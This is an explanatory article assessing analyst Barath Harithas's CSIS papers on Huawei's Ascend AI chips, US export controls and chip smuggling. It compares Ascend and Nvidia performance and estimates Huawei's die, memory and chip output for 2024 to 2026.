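# Barath Harithas on Huawei's Ascend AI chips and China's computing capacity

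## Who Harithas is and what he argues about Chinese chips

The Chinese company Huawei designs the Ascend family of AI accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Their main rivals are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which dominate the field. The United States has restricted the sale of Nvidia's GPUs to China since October 2022. How much computing power (compute) China has for training AI models on data and for running the trained models (inference) therefore depends partly on how good the Ascend chips are and how many of them Huawei can obtain.

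In 2024 and 2025, Barath Harithas, an export controls analyst, examined whether Huawei could replace Nvidia. He argues that it cannot in the short term, because its chips are one to two generations behind and there are too few of them. He thinks China may still have enough compute for one leading lab to keep up with its American rivals, since that lab can use both Nvidia and Huawei chips. He expected this to hold until a single training run needs millions of chips, which he predicted would happen around 2030.

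He wrote these papers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, where he was a senior fellow working on economics and international business. His papers there deal with how the controls work, how buyers evade them and what the controls cost America's partners. He discusses Ascend in some passages, taking most of the figures from the historian Chris Miller, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and the research group Epoch AI.

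### The papers

In the earliest paper, *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (April 2024), Harithas found that evasion is probably more common than observers suspect, because they underrate both the range of smuggling methods and how the risk compounds when smugglers combine them. He recommended that the US government certify chip distributors and require them to ship through pre-approved logistics companies, using digital waybills instead of paper ones, which are easy to forge. The logistics companies would report late shipments to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, so that BIS could make spot checks where it was most likely to find violations. Smuggling affects Ascend indirectly, because Chinese laboratories that get smuggled Nvidia chips need fewer Huawei chips.

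Harithas gave his fullest statement of what export controls are for in a short essay, *From Reaction to Strategy*. It appeared on 29 October in CSIS's *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race* (2024), a collection of advice for the next administration. On 12 December, he and Andreas Schumacher, a former visiting fellow at CSIS, published *Where the Chips Fall* (Harithas and Schumacher 2024), a guide to the Biden-era controls. Its only direct remark on Huawei's AI chips is that they depend on foreign memory.

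In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, published in January 2025, Harithas proposed that analysts judge the contest between the United States and China by compute. The title refers to artificial general intelligence, a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can. He argued that analysts should watch whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the Americans, rather than national totals. Huawei's Ascend chips make up about two fifths of the accelerators he projected for China at the end of 2025, and nearly all the rest are Nvidia models modified for the Chinese market.

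The last paper, *The AI Diffusion Framework* (February 2025), examines a rule from the final days of the Biden administration that would have rationed AI chips across most of the world. Ascend is relevant because a rationed country might turn to Huawei instead. Harithas (2025) thought this unlikely for the time being. He gave a paragraph each to a "quality gap", with Miller's figures for the Ascend 910B, and a "quantity gap", with projections from SemiAnalysis, and inferred that China would keep its scarce chips for its own use. He also expected customers who built on American cloud services and on CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, to find it increasingly expensive to leave. But he allowed that state money and forced localisation might bring Chinese chips level with Nvidia's, or nearly so, in the medium to long term.

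Harithas's published views on Ascend end in early 2025. His short-term assessment still held in 2026, when David Feith wrote for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

### What an AI accelerator consists of

An AI chip is sold as a package, a sealed unit containing several dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. One or more logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside them hold the model's parameters and intermediate results and feed them to the logic dies. The Ascend 910C, the newer of the two Huawei chips in Harithas's papers, joins two 910B logic dies with HBM, according to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*.

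HBM matters because processors can now handle data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, a problem engineers call the memory wall. HBM consists of eight to twelve layers of ordinary memory, stacked and connected vertically through the silicon. Harithas and Schumacher say it raises the data rate more than 130-fold, from 25 gigabytes a second with traditional memory to 3.35 terabytes a second. The problem is worse in large clusters, they say, because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results during a training run. Without fast memory, adding chips can do more harm than good.

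Few companies can make any of these parts. Nvidia and Huawei design their accelerators but rely on contract chipmakers to manufacture the logic dies. Taiwan's TSMC is the leading contract chipmaker, and SMIC is the strongest in China. SK Hynix held 53 percent of the HBM market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent. When Harithas and Schumacher wrote, Chinese manufacturers had not yet mastered HBM2E, an older generation, and Huawei's best AI chips used HBM2E from Samsung. Chip design software comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, and much of the production equipment comes from Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

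The scarcest machines are those for lithography, which print circuit patterns with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the newer kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and China cannot buy it. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and makes finer patterns with them by multi-patterning, which means splitting a dense pattern into several simpler ones and printing these one after another on the same layer. TSMC had done the same for its early 7-nanometre chips. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor, which showed that Chinese production had advanced well past the 14 to 16 nanometres at which Washington had meant to hold it.

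### What the United States has restricted

The United States restricted Huawei before it restricted China's AI chips as a whole. The first Trump administration put the company on the Entity List, so it could receive many American goods only under licence. In 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS extended its controls to any firm in the world that used American technology to make chips for Huawei, including TSMC.

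The controls of October 2022 applied to all of China. (Harithas and Schumacher date them to September, when the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI.) They cut off China's access to the most advanced chips, the software and machines for making such chips, and the components for building those machines. BIS set one threshold for a chip's total processing performance, a score based on how many operations it performs and the length of the numbers in them, and another for how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips. Nvidia promptly released the A800 and H800, which kept most of the power of its best chips but had slower connections.

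Harithas and Schumacher think BIS made two mistakes in that design. It underestimated how far a developer could get with large numbers of weaker chips, and it relied on connection speed, which manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after the sale. In October 2023 BIS dropped the speed criterion and lowered the performance score at which controls could apply from 4,800 to 1,600. It also began to count performance per unit of die area, which brought small but advanced chips under the controls. The new rules banned the A800 and H800, and Nvidia replaced them with the H20, a further reduced chip that suits inference better than training. To stop chips from reaching China through other countries, BIS extended the licensing rules to another 43 countries. The Dutch government had agreed in March 2023 to restrict ASML's most advanced DUV machines.

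In the third round of export controls, in December 2024, BIS banned sales to China of HBM2E and newer high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including the memory Huawei was buying from Samsung. Harithas and Schumacher thought this might be more effective than controlling GPUs alone, because few companies make HBM and every large training cluster needs it. BIS also extended its rules to chipmaking equipment produced abroad with American technology and, with multi-patterning in mind, to tools used on both old and new production lines. It added 140 companies to the Entity List, including several that it linked to Huawei.

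Since Harithas's last paper, US policy has loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The second Trump administration rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, BIS declared that Huawei had developed its Ascend chips in violation of US controls and warned that anyone who used them might also be breaking the law. The administration required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 to China, then approved sales in August in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much stronger chip. According to *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026), the administration reasons that such sales win market share for American firms while the United States keeps its lead in hardware.

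### What Harithas thinks the controls are for

Harithas argues that the "true litmus test" of export controls is whether they impede China's effort to make advanced chips for itself, in quantity. Restricted chips still reach China, and much of the debate over the controls is about whether they do, but he considers this a poor test. He thinks keeping such chips out still matters, though in *From Reaction to Strategy* he called controls on finished chips "at best a tool to increase acquisition costs for China in the short run".

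His argument is partly about size. Nvidia shipped over a million leading chips in 2023, each worth about $40,000, and a single freight box holds 609 of them, worth some $24 million in total. ASML sold 53 EUV machines that year. Harithas says each costs $350 million, travels in 13 truck-sized containers and 250 crates, and needs the maker's help long after delivery. A smuggler can hide a box of chips but could hardly hide an EUV machine. Because BIS is a small agency, Harithas wants it to focus where it can succeed, which means chipmaking machines (especially EUV), their spare parts and servicing, and design software.

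For the chips themselves, he proposed that BIS approve trustworthy sellers and shippers in advance, along the lines of his April report, instead of blacklisting suspicious companies. Smugglers set up new companies faster than BIS can blacklist them, but under his proposal a new front company would start without approval. He also wanted to bring in allies on terms that accounted for their commercial losses, because American restrictions alone leave other suppliers free to sell.

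Later evidence supports his account of the chips. In a working paper summarised in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The wide range reflects how little is known about the smuggling. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme. The accused allegedly sent servers to China through other Asian countries and set out dummy equipment to satisfy auditors, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

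His comparison is weaker for machines than it seems. He picked the easiest case, EUV, but Huawei's Chinese-made chips don't depend on it, because SMIC prints them with DUV machines. Equipment for that kind of production has reached Chinese factories without being smuggled. *Where the Chips Fall* describes an SMIC plant for advanced chips connected to one for older chips by an overhead track that carried wafers between them, so machines sold lawfully to the older-chip plant could be used for advanced chips. Equipment that American companies built in overseas factories could also go to advanced Chinese plants, provided no American took part. The Congressional Research Service adds that, according to some experts, Huawei made Ascend chips at plants that BIS had been told about but had not put on the Entity List. The size of these machines makes them hard to smuggle, but that doesn't help when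 the rules let them through. This strengthens his case for putting machines first, though it also means that enforcement there is harder than the figure of 53 suggests.

A more basic objection is that controls drive China to build the industry they are meant to prevent. Harithas's position on this is not quite settled. He wrote in February 2025 that China would pursue self-sufficiency whatever the United States did. This view has some support, since Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, years before the main restrictions. Yet in the same paper he described the 2019 sanctions on Huawei and the telecoms company ZTE as the shock that forced Beijing into a massive drive for independence. Both can be true if the controls hastened an existing policy, but in that case they also strengthened Huawei, and he did not try to estimate by how much.

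In his October essay, Harithas judges the export controls by whether China can manufacture advanced chips, but in his January paper he judges them by whether one Chinese laboratory can obtain enough chips from any source. The two tests become equivalent only at the scale he foresaw for 2030. A laboratory that needs 100,000 chips can combine smuggled chips, Nvidia's reduced-performance models and whatever Huawei can supply. One that needs several million cannot rely on smuggling, and Washington can stop the legal sales, which leaves Chinese factories as the only supply that Beijing controls.

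## How far the Ascend chips trail Nvidia's

Harithas's main evidence that Huawei was one to two generations behind is a comparison of chip speeds. In his CSIS paper on the diffusion rule, he gave the speed of the Ascend 910B, which he called Huawei's most advanced AI chip, as 280 to 400 teraFLOPS (trillions of arithmetic operations a second), and that of Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips as 2,250. He credited these figures to Chris Miller and calculated that Nvidia's chips were 5.6 to 8 times as fast.

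The range reflects differences between several products, not uncertainty about one chip. Analysts at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, found at least four versions of the 910B in Huawei's technical documents, with ratings from 280 to 400 teraFLOPS. Harithas used Nvidia's best chip, so the fair comparison is with Huawei's best, which gives a ratio of 5.6.

Both ratings are for 16-bit numbers, so they are comparable. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, so comparing ratings for different formats can be very misleading. In his January CSIS paper, Harithas gave the speed of Nvidia's H100 as 4,000 teraFLOPS, but its 16-bit rating is 989. The higher figure is for 8-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip half the calculations because they involve zeros. Comparing it with the 910B's 400 teraFLOPS would make the H100 seem ten times as fast instead of about two and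 a half times.

A bigger problem is that the comparison leaves out memory bandwidth, the links between chips and the software that runs them. It also leaves out the 910C, although Harithas included that chip in his production figures a paragraph later.

### The 910C

The 910C's second logic die roughly doubles its rating. The 910B figures below are CSET's for the fastest version of that chip. The other figures are from *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

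| Chip | Released | 16-bit teraFLOPS | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 910B | 2022 | 400 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Huawei 910C | 2024 | 752 | 128 | 3.2 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 989 | 80 | 3.3 |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 2024 | 2,250 | 192 | 8.0 |

By these figures, the B200 is three times as fast as the 910C, about half the lead Harithas reported. The 910C comes close to the H100, which Nvidia released two years earlier. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the H200, which the US government now lets Nvidia sell to China, has about 32 percent more processing power than the 910C and 50 percent more memory bandwidth.

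CSET's account of the 910C conflicts with this. According to CSET, Huawei planned for the 910C to double the 910B's performance but then cut it back to the 910B's level, perhaps because of manufacturing problems. CSET bases this on Huawei's documents, which first listed 50 processing cores for the top 910C and later only 24. Its analysis appears to date from 2024, before Huawei shipped the 910C in volume.

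Huawei's own engineers have since described the finished chip in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They report two identical dies with 24 matrix cores each, so the 24 in the later documents is probably the count for one die. Their performance figures imply a rating of about 1,500 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, which confirms that the chip has roughly twice the performance of one at the 910B's level.

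### Why rated speed overstates useful speed

The memory wall, which Harithas and Schumacher describe in their CSIS guide, can keep a chip well below its rated speed. How much this matters depends on the task. Prefill, the stage when a model reads a prompt, depends mostly on arithmetic speed, because the model processes many tokens (word fragments) at once and uses each parameter it fetches from memory in many calculations. Decode, the stage when it writes an answer, depends mostly on memory bandwidth, because the model has to reread its parameters and its record of the conversation at every step.

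Limited memory bandwidth slows Nvidia's chips too. The B200 has 2.5 times the 910C's bandwidth but three times its arithmetic speed, so the 910C has slightly more bandwidth for each calculation. The 910C's memory is a weakness in absolute terms, but it doesn't make the chip's rating any less reliable than the B200's.

Ratings also depend on what the maker counts. CSET found that a quarter of the 910B's apparent gain over the original Ascend 910, from 320 to 400 teraFLOPS, came from Huawei starting to include a second type of processing unit in the total. The fastest 910B is rated 28 percent above Nvidia's older A100, but in practice the 910B did worse than its rating suggests. According to TechRadar's *Huawei claims its AI chip is faster than Nvidia A100*, a Huawei executive said that it delivered 80 percent of the A100's efficiency in training language models, though it could beat the A100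 in some other tests.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek tested the 910C and found that it delivered about 60 percent of an H100's performance, compared with 76 percent on paper. Blablová and Rahman take 60 percent of the H100's rated 989 teraFLOPS to get 593, or about 80 percent of the 910C's maximum. But SemiAnalysis measured only 700 to 750 teraFLOPS on the H100. If DeepSeek was comparing measured speeds, the 910C reached only 420 to 450 teraFLOPS, which is at most 60 percent of its maximum.

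Software probably explains part of the shortfall. Developers usually write AI models in frameworks such as PyTorch, and a lower software layer translates their code into instructions for a particular chip. Nvidia's layer is CUDA, and Huawei's is CANN, which appeared more than a decade later. Blablová and Rahman report that developers find CANN unstable and poorly documented, and that Huawei has sent engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to help them move code from CUDA.

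Software can matter more than the choice of chip. Epoch AI cites a test of two programs for running models on the same type of Nvidia rack. At the same response speed, one produced 1,920 tokens a second per GPU and the other 9,228.

The most detailed measurements of the 910C come from Zuo and colleagues, who work for Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow. They ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on 256 Huawei chips, using 96 to read prompts (prefill) and 160 to write responses (decode). Each prefill chip read 5,655 tokens a second, against 6,288 for an H100 running SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. Each decode chip wrote 1,943 tokens a second, against 2,172 for an H100. The Huawei chips therefore reached about 90 percent of an H100's speed at both stages, better than their ratings would suggest.

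These results cover only inference on one model, for which the engineers had tuned the whole system. They took the Nvidia figures from other teams' published results. Even so, the details suggest that CANN can use an Ascend chip almost as fully as CUDA uses one of Nvidia's. In the calculations that relate tokens to one another, the Huawei chip reached 65 percent of its maximum speed and Nvidia's H800 reached 67 percent. Most customers can't get help from the people who built the system, though, so their results may be closer to DeepSeek's 60 percent.

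### Which chips developers have used

Harithas also found that two of the 263 AI models with known hardware in Epoch AI's records had used Ascend chips, while 31 Chinese organisations had relied on Nvidia. Blablová and Rahman similarly found that developers had trained more than 90 percent of the 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 on Western hardware.

This is good evidence of what developers preferred, but weak evidence of what the chips can do. For most of that period Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei probably didn't market the 910B before 2023. A laboratory might also have avoided Ascend chips because few were on sale, its code was written for CUDA, or it feared American sanctions. Harithas doesn't say how many of the 263 models came from China, and developers elsewhere had little reason to buy from Huawei.

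### Whether the gap is narrowing

Harithas forecast that Chinese chips might eventually be "on par or slightly behind", but he gave no date, and so far Huawei has fallen further behind.

Huawei's chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR, for prefill, has 128 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. The 950DT, which Huawei scheduled for the end of the year, has 144 gigabytes with a bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. Epoch AI puts the 950DT at about 1,000 teraFLOPS for 8-bit numbers, half the H100's rate, with memory bandwidth similar to the H100's.

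The 910C, which has no hardware for that 8-bit format, reaches about three quarters of an H100 on 16-bit numbers. By this measure, Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is weaker than the 910C it replaces. Epoch AI thinks manufacturing is the reason. Huawei reduced the two logic dies from about 665 square millimetres each to about 400, probably because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect. But unlike the 910C, the 950 can work with 4-bit numbers, at 2,000 teraFLOPS, and its hardware supports the way of organising calculations that CUDA is built on, which should make it easier to program.

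Nvidia's B300 reaches 13,500 teraFLOPS on 4-bit numbers, almost seven times as many as the 950DT. The gap is smaller per dollar. If the 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, and the B300 costs $40,000, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia until at least 2030. The Ascend 970, planned for late 2028, is likely to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024. Even if the lag in years stays constant, the performance gap can grow. If the leader's chips double in speed every two years, the chips of a rival four years behind are a quarter as fast. If the leader's chips start doubling in speed every year, the same lag eventually leaves the rival's chips a sixteenth as fast.

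Nvidia can improve its chips faster because it has more ways to do so. A chip's speed depends on how densely the maker can pack transistors, how large each die is and how many dies fit in a package, and gains in the three multiply. TSMC's process for Rubin, Nvidia's generation after Blackwell, fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, while SMIC's best fits 113 million. Huawei plans to double its chips' speed twice by 2028, but SMIC's next process should add only about 20 percent to density, so most of the gain must come from larger dies or more of them. Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its dies are denser.

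Forecasts of Nvidia's lead depend heavily on release dates. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's chips to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, and Feith gives a similar figure. That ratio appears to compare Nvidia's Rubin with Huawei's Ascend 950. Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960, with twice the 950's speed, at the end of 2027, which would cut the ratio to about nine. For 2028, Epoch AI gives a range of 9 to 18, depending on the speed of Nvidia's next chip, Rubin Ultra.

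In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire projected a 26-fold gap for late 2027 from the two companies' 2025 roadmaps. Nvidia has since reportedly delayed its Rubin Ultra racks to 2028. All these estimates still show a larger gap in 2027 than in 2025.

Harithas's forecast therefore looks wrong for this decade. For the 2030s, Huawei is counting on a technique it calls LogicFolding, which stacks logic dies to fit more transistors into the same area. The company plans to first use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. Nvidia is expected to stack logic dies in 2028, and to make them on a much denser process.

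### Linking more chips together

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384, which became public after Harithas's last paper, links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, links 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, calculated that the Huawei system has almost twice the computing power and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth. Each of its chips is about a third as fast as Nvidia's, but it has more than five times as many. It also uses 4.1 times the electricity, or 2.5 times as much for each calculation. Patel and his colleagues consider this acceptable for China, which is adding power plants quickly and is short of chips rather than electricity.

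A 910C exchanges data with the rest of its system at about 40 percent of a B200's rate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. But all 384 chips in the CloudMatrix cluster share the fast network, whereas data leaving an Nvidia rack slows to about a ninth of its speed inside the rack.

This helps with models such as DeepSeek-R1, which consist of many small "experts" and send each token to only a few of them. Zuo and colleagues placed one expert on each die and spread the model over 320 dies. In a separate test with 256 dies, collecting the experts' results took 149 microseconds, compared with 360 on the same number of Nvidia H800s. But the H800s used a conventional network between servers, so the test doesn't show that Huawei's system beats Nvidia's 72-chip rack.

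Huawei planned a much larger system of 8,192 Ascend 950s for the end of 2026. Epoch AI argues that Huawei cannot give every pair of chips a full-speed connection at that size, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this.

McGuire is willing to assume that Huawei can link its chips without any loss, and says that US government analysts made the same assumption in 2024. He objects that large systems are of little use if Huawei can build only a few. By the ratings above, Huawei needs about 215 Ascend 910Cs, containing 430 logic dies, to match the arithmetic performance of one 72-GPU Nvidia rack.

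## Where the parts come from and how many chips result

In his January CSIS paper, Harithas put Huawei's output of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs over 2024 and 2025 at 1.9 million. In his CSIS paper on the diffusion rule, a month later, he put it at 1.8 million. Both figures come from SemiAnalysis projections, and he did not explain the difference. More seriously, he listed the 1.9 million chips under "Domestic production". Huawei designed them in China, but most of the important parts came from Taiwan and South Korea.

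The clearest evidence comes from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to find out who made them. In August 2025, it announced that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C (TechInsights, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the firm found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several samples. GMX's *Huawei ‘powered top AI chips with tech from Samsung, TSMC’* identifies the memory as HBM2E. A few samples can't show what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts, but SemiAnalysis reported that the US government, TechInsights and others had found TSMC dies in every 910B and 910C they obtained.

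Harithas does not discuss the TSMC dies in these papers. His label matched the account that SMIC made both chips, which The Next Platform's *The Separate But Equal AI Realms Of China And The US* called the "official word" in 2025. There was already evidence against this account when he wrote. Notebookcheck reports that TSMC said the die in the 910C was the same one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024. Harithas himself had written in December 2024 that Huawei depended on Samsung for memory.

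### Logic dies from TSMC

The United States barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei in 2020, so Huawei ordered through intermediaries. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of 7-nanometre wafers through a company called Sophgo.

Estimates of how many dies these orders produced vary. Gregory Allen, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, wrote in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (CSIS, March 2025) that government officials had told him the number was more than 2 million. Six months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) put it at more than 2.9 million.

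Each 910C needs two dies, so 2 million dies are enough for 1 million chips. Some chips fail during packaging, when the manufacturer joins the dies to each other and to the memory. Allen's industry sources said about 75 percent survived, which leaves 750,000 working 910Cs. The same calculation for 2.9 million dies gives almost 1.1 million. Huawei could get more chips from the same stock by making 910Bs, which need only one die each, but a 910B has about half the computing power of a 910C.

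### Logic dies from SMIC

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months. After that, Huawei would depend on SMIC, which makes 7-nanometre chips by multi-patterning with DUV machines. Allen put SMIC's output in early 2025 at about 20,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. He estimated that a wafer holds about 80 dies of the 910B's size, and a source told him that only about 16 of these, or 20 percent, worked fully.

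This yield is low partly because the dies are large. In the simplest model, with defects spread at random across the wafer, the yield is e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, the same density of defects would leave only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies working. For the 910B's 665 square millimetres, the formula gives 18 percent, close to what Allen's source reported. For the Ascend 950's dies of about 400 square millimetres, it gives 35 percent, so SMIC would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

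The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that SMIC's yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 percent. Allen's sources denied this. He suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work at reduced performance, which Huawei's customers rarely want. If the higher figure were right, SMIC could make twice as many Ascend dies from the same number of wafers.

Harithas warned in January 2025 that China would hide its manufacturing capacity and yields, and that Washington might learn of major advances one to two years late. He was right about yields, since taking a finished chip apart can show who made its dies but not how many defective ones the factory threw away. Yet he gave no range for his own production figures, which depended on yield estimates.

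SMIC's capacity has probably grown faster than its critics expected. Allen reports that in 2024 SMIC had enough lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, deposition and inspection. His sources said SMIC got these tools from other Chinese factories, including SiEn and Pensun, which had told American suppliers they would use them only for older kinds of chip. SMIC then expected to reach 50,000 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues estimated 45,000, rising to 60,000 in 2026.

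At a yield of 20 percent, 50,000 wafers a month would provide 800,000 working Ascend dies, enough for 300,000 910Cs after packaging losses. SMIC is unlikely to use all its capacity this way, because it also makes Huawei's phone processors and serves other customers, but about 5,200 wafers a month would be enough to supply a million working dies a year. Patel and colleagues therefore concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production after 2025. Huawei is also building its own factories. It spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022.

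### Huawei's work on EUV machines

EUV machines would let Chinese factories print finer patterns in fewer steps. Harithas relayed reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to use it for 5-nanometre production by 2026 and volume manufacturing by 2027. The prototype makes light much as ASML's machines do, by firing a laser at droplets of tin. He also described a more experimental project to generate the light with an electron beam. He presented both as allegations and did not say how likely Huawei was to succeed.

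The schedule now looks much too optimistic. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to have its own advanced lithography machines before 2030, and it expects SMIC to use DUV for the Ascend chips planned up to late 2028. SMIC has still come close to the 5-nanometre target without EUV. N+3, its newest process in mass production, packs transistors about as densely as a 5- to 6-nanometre process. This fits another of Harithas's arguments, that analysts should not assume China has to follow the Western path from DUV to EUV. But DUV needs extra printing steps, which make production slower and more expensive, and Epoch AI doesn't expect them to close the density gap with TSMC.

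### High-bandwidth memory

Memory has turned out to be a tighter limit than logic dies. Harithas and Schumacher had suggested in their CSIS guide that HBM controls might work better than controls on GPUs alone. But Washington gave buyers months of warning before its HBM ban took effect. The plan leaked to the press in August 2024, BIS announced the rule on 2 December, and companies had until 31 December to comply. Allen criticized this as a compromise that gave up the advantage of surprise. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the last month before the deadline. Its direct shipments came to 11.4 million stacks in all, and other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million.

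Each 910C uses eight stacks of 16 gigabytes, so 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million chips, before packaging losses. Epoch AI has estimated how quickly Huawei used them:

- It assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These chips contain about 6.1 million stacks.
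- Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of chips survive packaging, slightly more than Allen's sources reported. Huawei would then have used about 7.6 million stacks, including those lost in failed chips.
- That leaves 2.8 million, enough for about 280,000 more working 910Cs in 2026.

The stockpile therefore delayed the effect of the ban by a year or more. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory, Huawei could have made 1,175,000 Ascends in 2025 instead of 805,000. For 2026, they expected China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. With unlimited memory, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. They also point out that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM, but not to restore access to TSMC or to lithography machines.

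Epoch AI agrees that HBM is what limits Huawei's output in 2026, which is good evidence that Harithas and Schumacher picked the right component. This doesn't settle whether HBM controls work better than GPU controls, because HBM controls limit the chips China can make, while GPU controls limit the ones it can buy. If China could buy Nvidia's best chips freely, a shortage of memory for Ascend would matter much less.

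HBM also gets through the controls, even though few companies make it. Patel and colleagues found that two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, had supplied China with HBM attached to chips that did not work. They believe this stopped after they exposed it. Epoch AI assumes some smuggling continued. It estimates the amount from unexplained rises in the two companies' revenue, and calls the estimate highly speculative.

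### Estimates for 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The two-year total of 1.31 million is 31 percent below Harithas's figure of 1.9 million and 27 percent below his figure of 1.8 million. His figures also came from SemiAnalysis, so the difference is largely the firm's revision of its own forecast and not an independent test of his.

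The earlier projections may have counted dies instead of finished chips. The 2025 shipments include 653,000 910Cs with two dies each and 152,000 910Bs with one, or about 1.46 million dies. If all the chips shipped in 2024 were 910Bs, they would add 507,000 dies, for a total of 1.97 million. That would explain the whole gap with Harithas's higher figure. However, he calls the units GPUs and does not say how SemiAnalysis counted them.

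The memory shortage is another possible explanation. If Huawei had made all 1,175,000 chips that its die supply allowed in 2025, the two-year total would have been 1.68 million, much closer to both of his figures. A forecast made before the HBM ban, or one that underestimated its effect, could easily have been that high.

Epoch AI estimates about 800,000 chips for 2025. This adds less support than an independent estimate would, because Epoch AI's model of Huawei's memory supply starts from the same 13 million stacks and relies on SemiAnalysis for other data. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) called 800,000 a very aggressive assumption and said it was double the highest public estimates, but SemiAnalysis has published an estimate of almost exactly that number.

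The US government's estimate was far lower. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000" (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*; Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Patel and colleagues consider this far too low.

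Kessler may have meant only chips with dies made in China. By Allen's figures, SMIC could supply dies for 200,000 910Cs a year with about 2,800 wafers a month, or 14 percent of its 7-nanometre output in early 2025. That share is plausible because SMIC earned more from phone processors. But Kessler did not say he was excluding the TSMC dies, and if his figure covers all the Ascends Huawei could finish in 2025, it is hard to reconcile with a stock of 2 million dies and a year's supply of memory.

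| Estimate | Period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harithas, January 2025 | 2024 and 2025 | 1.9 million | 910Bs and 910Cs, listed as domestic production |
| Harithas, February 2025 | To the end of 2025 | 1.8 million | 910Bs and 910Cs produced |
| Kessler | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity; source of dies not stated |
| Patel and colleagues | 2024 | 507,000 | Finished chips shipped, with TSMC or SMIC dies |
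| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | The same |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished chips produced |

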